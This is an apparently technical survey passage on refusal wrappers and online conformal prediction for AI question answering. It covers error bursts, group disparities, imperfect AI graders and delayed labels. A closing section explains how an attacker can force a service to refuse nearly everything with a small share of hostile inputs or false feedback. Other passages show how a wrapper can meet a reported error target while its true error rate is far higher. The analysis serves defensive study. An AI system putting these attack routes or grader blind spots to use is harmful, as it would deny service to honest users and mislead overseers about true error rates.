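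A noisy version of the model, in which no rule in the class has to be correct, needs a different goal, such as making only a few more errors than the best rule in the class. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis by Carolin Heinzler, begins to study this version and describes the work as a first step towards more general strategies.

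## Errors that a satisfied long-run rate still permits

A long-run target limits only the total number of wrong answers. They can still all come within an hour or all go to the same users. The total includes only the errors reported in the feedback, which can be inaccurate, late or dishonest.

### Bursts of wrong answers

Suppose basic SafePredict runs with a fixed learning rate η and a target error rate ε = 5%, and the base model has been right 1,000 times in a row. Each right prediction raises the log-odds of answering by 0.05η, and each wrong one lowers them by 0.95η. It would therefore take 50/0.95, or about 52, consecutive wrong predictions to bring the odds back to their starting value. At that point 4.9% of all predictions would have been wrong, so the overall error rate would still meet the 5% target.

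With η = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.5, the wrapper answers with probability above 99% on each of the first 43 errors. If the burst never ends, it gives about 53 wrong answers. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) likewise notes that meeting the long-run rate does not ensure reliable prediction sets at any particular time.

One remedy is to lower the cap β on the probability of answering, which Kocak and colleagues left at 1. If the base model is always right, a capped wrapper without weight shifting eventually refuses a share (1 − β)/(1 − e^(−ηε)) of inputs. The table gives this share for η = 0.5 and ε = 5%, and the expected number of wrong answers if the model then fails completely.

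| Cap β | Refusals while the model is always right | Wrong answers in an endless burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cap) | almost none | 53 after 1,000 right predictions, 52,600 after a million |
| 0.999975 | 0.1% | 15 |
| 0.99975 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.999 | 4% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 2 |

Even a very slight cap makes bursts much shorter, but it works less well at low learning rates. With η = 0.05, the cap of 0.999975 causes about ten times as many refusals and lets through about 97 wrong answers.

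### Guarantees for every time window

The cap also limits errors in every window of consecutive inputs. SafePredict's proof requires the always-refusing expert to have some weight at the start. A cap keeps this weight at 1 − β or higher in every round, so the proof can start anywhere. For any window, it gives

(expected wrong answers) − ε × (expected answers) ≤ (1/η) ln[1/(1 − β)] + (1 − ε)² η V*,

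where V* is the variance of the number of answers in that window. With η = 0.5 and β = 0.999975, the first term is about 21. The second can be much larger in a long window. If the probability of answering stays near one half, it permits about 0.11 excess errors per input. A lower η would reduce the second term but raise the first, so no single learning rate suits windows of every length.

Strongly adaptive methods address this by running many copies of a learner at once. In a typical design, a new copy starts every round and lasts one round, another starts every second round and lasts two, another starts every fourth round and lasts four, and so on. About 20 copies are active after a million inputs. The method in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) combines the active copies into one prediction set. A recently started copy has no credit from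 an earlier good run, so it can react quickly to a burst.

The usual measure of success is strongly adaptive regret, which *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) defines as the largest regret over all windows of a given length. For a refusal wrapper with SafePredict's losses, the regret against always refusing equals the excess errors in the window, so a bound on strongly adaptive regret directly limits bursts of errors.

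Prediction sets lack this direct link. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that low regret does not guarantee coverage on adversarial sequences. The loss for prediction sets depends on how far the cut-off is from the true label's score. Suppose this score is always 0.5 and the cut-off in round t is 0.5 − 1/t. Every set misses its label, but the misses get so narrow that the total loss grows only like ln T. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that this gap also affects strongly adaptive methods. It leaves open how to keep sets informative during drift while meeting a long-run constraint on every sequence.

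Guarantees for short windows are necessarily loose. The number of errors permitted above the target in a window of k inputs typically grows like √k, times a logarithmic factor. Even without that factor, a 5% target would permit a 6% error rate over 10,000 answers and 15% over 100.

A wrapper that reacts to short windows also reacts to errors that cluster by chance. If a base model is wrong on 4% of inputs, independently, about 19% of windows of 20 inputs contain at least two errors. Those windows have an error rate of 10% or more, even though the model meets a long-run target of 5%.

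### Groups with different error rates

ExAUL's tests on mixed question streams show how an overall rate can hide differences between groups. Lee and colleagues tested the random mixes of TriviaQA and Natural Questions described earlier, as well as streams with all the TriviaQA questions first. The table gives the overall error rate among answers when the target was 10%.

| Share of Natural Questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
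|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, random mix | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1, random mix | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4, TriviaQA first | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA first | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The error rate was about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, and hardly depended on the mix of the two. So even where the overall rate was 7.0%, below the 10% target, users who asked the harder questions, those in Natural Questions, got wrong answers at 1.6 to 2.1 times the target rate. With rates of 18% and 6%, the overall rate meets the target as long as at most a third of the answers are for Natural Questions.

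Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that if a minority group makes up a share α of inputs, a method can miss the label for every member and still meet a miss rate of α. Similarly, a refusal wrapper can meet a 5% error target while giving only wrong answers to a group that receives 5% of its answers, if all its other answers are right.

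### Guarantees for each group

If the groups do not overlap and the wrapper can identify an input's group before answering, the simplest remedy is a separate wrapper for each group. Each wrapper then has its own guarantee but learns from fewer inputs. With the best learning rate and ε = 5%, SafePredict limits the excess to 1.6 percentage points after 10,000 expected answers. If those answers are divided equally among 100 groups, the limit for each group is 15.8 points.

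Groups defined by attributes such as age and sex overlap, and a separate wrapper for every combination soon has too little data. The multi-group version of adaptive conformal inference that Ramalingam and colleagues analyse uses one number θⱼ per group instead:

1. Set the cut-off for an input to the sum of θⱼ over all groups it belongs to.
2. If the prediction set misses the label, raise θⱼ by γ(1 − α) for each of those groups.
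3. If the set contains the label, lower θⱼ by γα for each of those groups.

If every θⱼ starts at zero, adding up the changes gives

(misses in group j) − α × (inputs in group j) = θⱼ/γ.

This is the argument behind ordinary adaptive conformal inference, applied to each group. Limiting θⱼ is the difficult part, because one group's θⱼ can become very high while another's becomes very low and their sum stays moderate. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that no θⱼ grows faster than √T. This is a weak guarantee for a rare group, since √T is about 316 after 100,000 inputs. In their experiments θⱼ stayed much smaller, and they conjecture that a better bound holds when each input either belongs to a group or does not.

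Bharti and colleagues' method, POGO, has no learning rate to tune. Each group has a fictitious account for bets on whether the next set will miss. If the group's miss rate stays away from α, its account grows exponentially. But POGO uses the bets to set the cut-offs so that the accounts' combined total can grow only about linearly when the scores are bounded. No group's miss rate can therefore deviate far from α.

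The bound depends on the number of groups k because each account starts with 1/k of the money, which adds ln k to a logarithmic term. For 100,000 inputs, α = 5% and scores between 0 and 1, a group with 10,000 members can deviate by at most 1.5 percentage points when there is one group and 1.8 points when there are 1,000. Group size matters far more. With 100 groups, the limit is 6.9 points for a group of 1,000 members and 37 points for a group of 100.

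*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives a stricter guarantee for overlapping groups. It controls the miss rate within each group separately for each value of the cut-off, so sets that are too large cannot offset sets that are too small. Bharti and colleagues note that this method cannot react quickly to changes in the data.

All these guarantees limit misses among a group's inputs, not errors among the answers given to that group. To limit those errors, a refusal wrapper would need low regret within each group relative to always refusing, which limits the group's excess errors just as it does for time windows. This could require refusing many inputs in a hard group. For example, to keep GPT-5.4's error rate among its answers to 10% on Natural Questions, a threshold wrapper would have to refuse nearly every question, because more than 10% of the draft answers tied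 at the maximum confidence score are wrong.

### Graders that disagree with people

The feedback in Lee and colleagues' question-answering experiments came from GPT-5.4-nano, which matched human labels on 91.69% of about 4,300 responses to Natural Questions. The 8.31% disagreement rate is larger than a 5% target.

Since the wrapper controls only the reported error rate, the true rate among answers depends on two kinds of grading mistake:

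true error rate = reported error rate + (share of answers wrongly passed) − (share of answers wrongly failed).

The true rate is therefore at most the reported rate plus the share of answers on which the grader and people disagree. If that share is 8.31%, the true rate could be as high as 13.3% when the reported rate is 5%. With the same share, the true rate for ExAUL with GPT-5.4 on Natural Questions, reported as 18.1%, could be anywhere from 9.8% to 26.4%. If the grader wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, the reported and true rates are equal.

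This calculation needs the disagreement rate among answered inputs, but the published figure covers responses from earlier work, not the answers ExAUL sent. If the disagreement rate is 8.31% over all drafts and the service answers half of them, the rate among answers could be as high as 16.6%.

Selection by the wrapper can cause this kind of concentration. Suppose that on half of a service's questions, 20% of drafts are wrong, but the grader passes four out of five of these errors and reports an error rate of 4%. On the other half, 10% of drafts are wrong and the grader catches them all. If confidence separates the two halves, a wrapper with a 5% target learns to answer only the first half. The reported error rate is then 4%, but the true rate is 20%. The grader agrees with people on 92% of all drafts but on only 84% of those the wrapper sends.

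Lee and colleagues' tests with random feedback errors do not cover this case. When they flipped up to 10% of the feedback, ExAUL's true error rate exceeded the 20% target by at most 0.8 percentage points. Even when they turned 20% of the thumbs-downs into thumbs-ups, the grader wrongly passed only about 4% of answers, and these mistakes were unrelated to confidence.

A service can estimate how often the grader passes wrong answers by having people check a random sample of the answers it passed. If they check 300 and find no errors, then at most 1% of the passed answers are wrong, with 95% confidence. The service can then set the wrapper's target to 4% to keep the true error rate at or below 5%. The checks have to continue because the grader's accuracy may change with the questions. If the grader wrongly passes more than 5% of answers, the true rate exceeds 5% even when the reported rate is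 zero.

### Labels that arrive late

Suppose each label arrives 500 rounds late, and the base model fails after the 1,000 correct predictions in the first example. For the next 500 rounds, SafePredict still receives labels from before the failure, so it keeps answering. It gives about 553 wrong answers instead of 53, and its error rate among answers reaches 36%.

For the moving confidence threshold with a fixed step γ, the effect on the long-run bound is simple. When the threshold passes 1, the wrapper stops answering, but feedback on up to D + 1 answers may still be outstanding, and each wrong one adds 1 − ε to the excess. The limit on excess errors therefore becomes

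(1 − τ₁)/γ + (1 − ε)(D + 1).

With γ = 0.01, τ₁ = 0.5 and ε = 5%, a delay of 500 rounds raises the limit from 51 to 526. The limit applies to the whole stream, however many bursts it contains.

When labels arrive D rounds late, SafePredict can keep its guarantee by running D + 1 separate copies in turn. Each copy receives its last label before its next input, so the original proof applies to it. Adding up the bounds for all copies shows that the limit on the excess grows by a factor of at most √(D + 1). With a delay of 99 rounds, the limit after 10,000 expected answers rises from 1.6 to 15.8 percentage points, and it returns to 1.6 only after a million expected answers. Each copy also has to learn separately that the base model is good. At η = 0.5, a model with a 2% error rate causes about 45 refusals per copy, or 4,500 across the 100 copies.

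Another option is to limit the number of answers awaiting feedback. If the threshold wrapper allows at most 50 at a time, a delay of 500 rounds adds about 47 excess errors instead of 475. But the wrapper can then answer at most 10% of inputs.

### Forcing the wrapper to refuse

Refusals never violate the target, so an attacker can use them to shut down a service. Suppose the base model is wrong on 2% of honest users' inputs and ε = 5%. If the attacker sends slightly more than 3% of all inputs and the base model is wrong on each of them, the base model's overall error rate exceeds 5%. SafePredict eventually refuses nearly everything, including the honest users' inputs.

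The attack can work quickly on a new service. With η = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.5, an attacker who sends 4% of inputs reduces the probability of answering to 1% after about 1,000 inputs, 40 of them hostile. Because SafePredict uses full feedback, hostile inputs lower this probability even when the wrapper refuses them.

False feedback has the same effect. At a 2% error rate, the attacker needs to mark only slightly more than 3% of the correct predictions as wrong. The true error rate is then lower than the reported one, so the wrapper remains valid. The moving threshold with γ = 0.01 and τ₁ = 0.5 is even easier to shut down, because 53 consecutive thumbs-downs stop it permanently.

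In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the simulated adversary's hard questions similarly made ExAUL refuse more often, which lowered its error rate. If an evaluation reported only that rate, this would look like a success, even though a real service might have become useless.

Protection against bursts makes these attacks easier. With the cap of 0.999975 and η = 0.5, 20 wrong predictions in a row reduce the probability of answering from 99.9% to about 7%, and it takes about 100 right predictions to raise it back to 50%. Without the cap, the same attack after 1,000 right predictions would have almost no effect.

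A separate wrapper for each account would stop one user's inputs from causing refusals for everyone else. But each wrapper would have to learn from scratch that the base model is reliable, and with a 2% error rate and η = 0.5, it would refuse about a third of a new user's first 100 questions. A service could instead keep one wrapper and limit each account to 1% of the updates, so that the attacker in the example above would need at least four accounts. That helps only if accounts are hard to create. The learners for streams with inserted inputs limit refusals on ordinary inputs even under attack, but they require the correct rule to belong to a known class.
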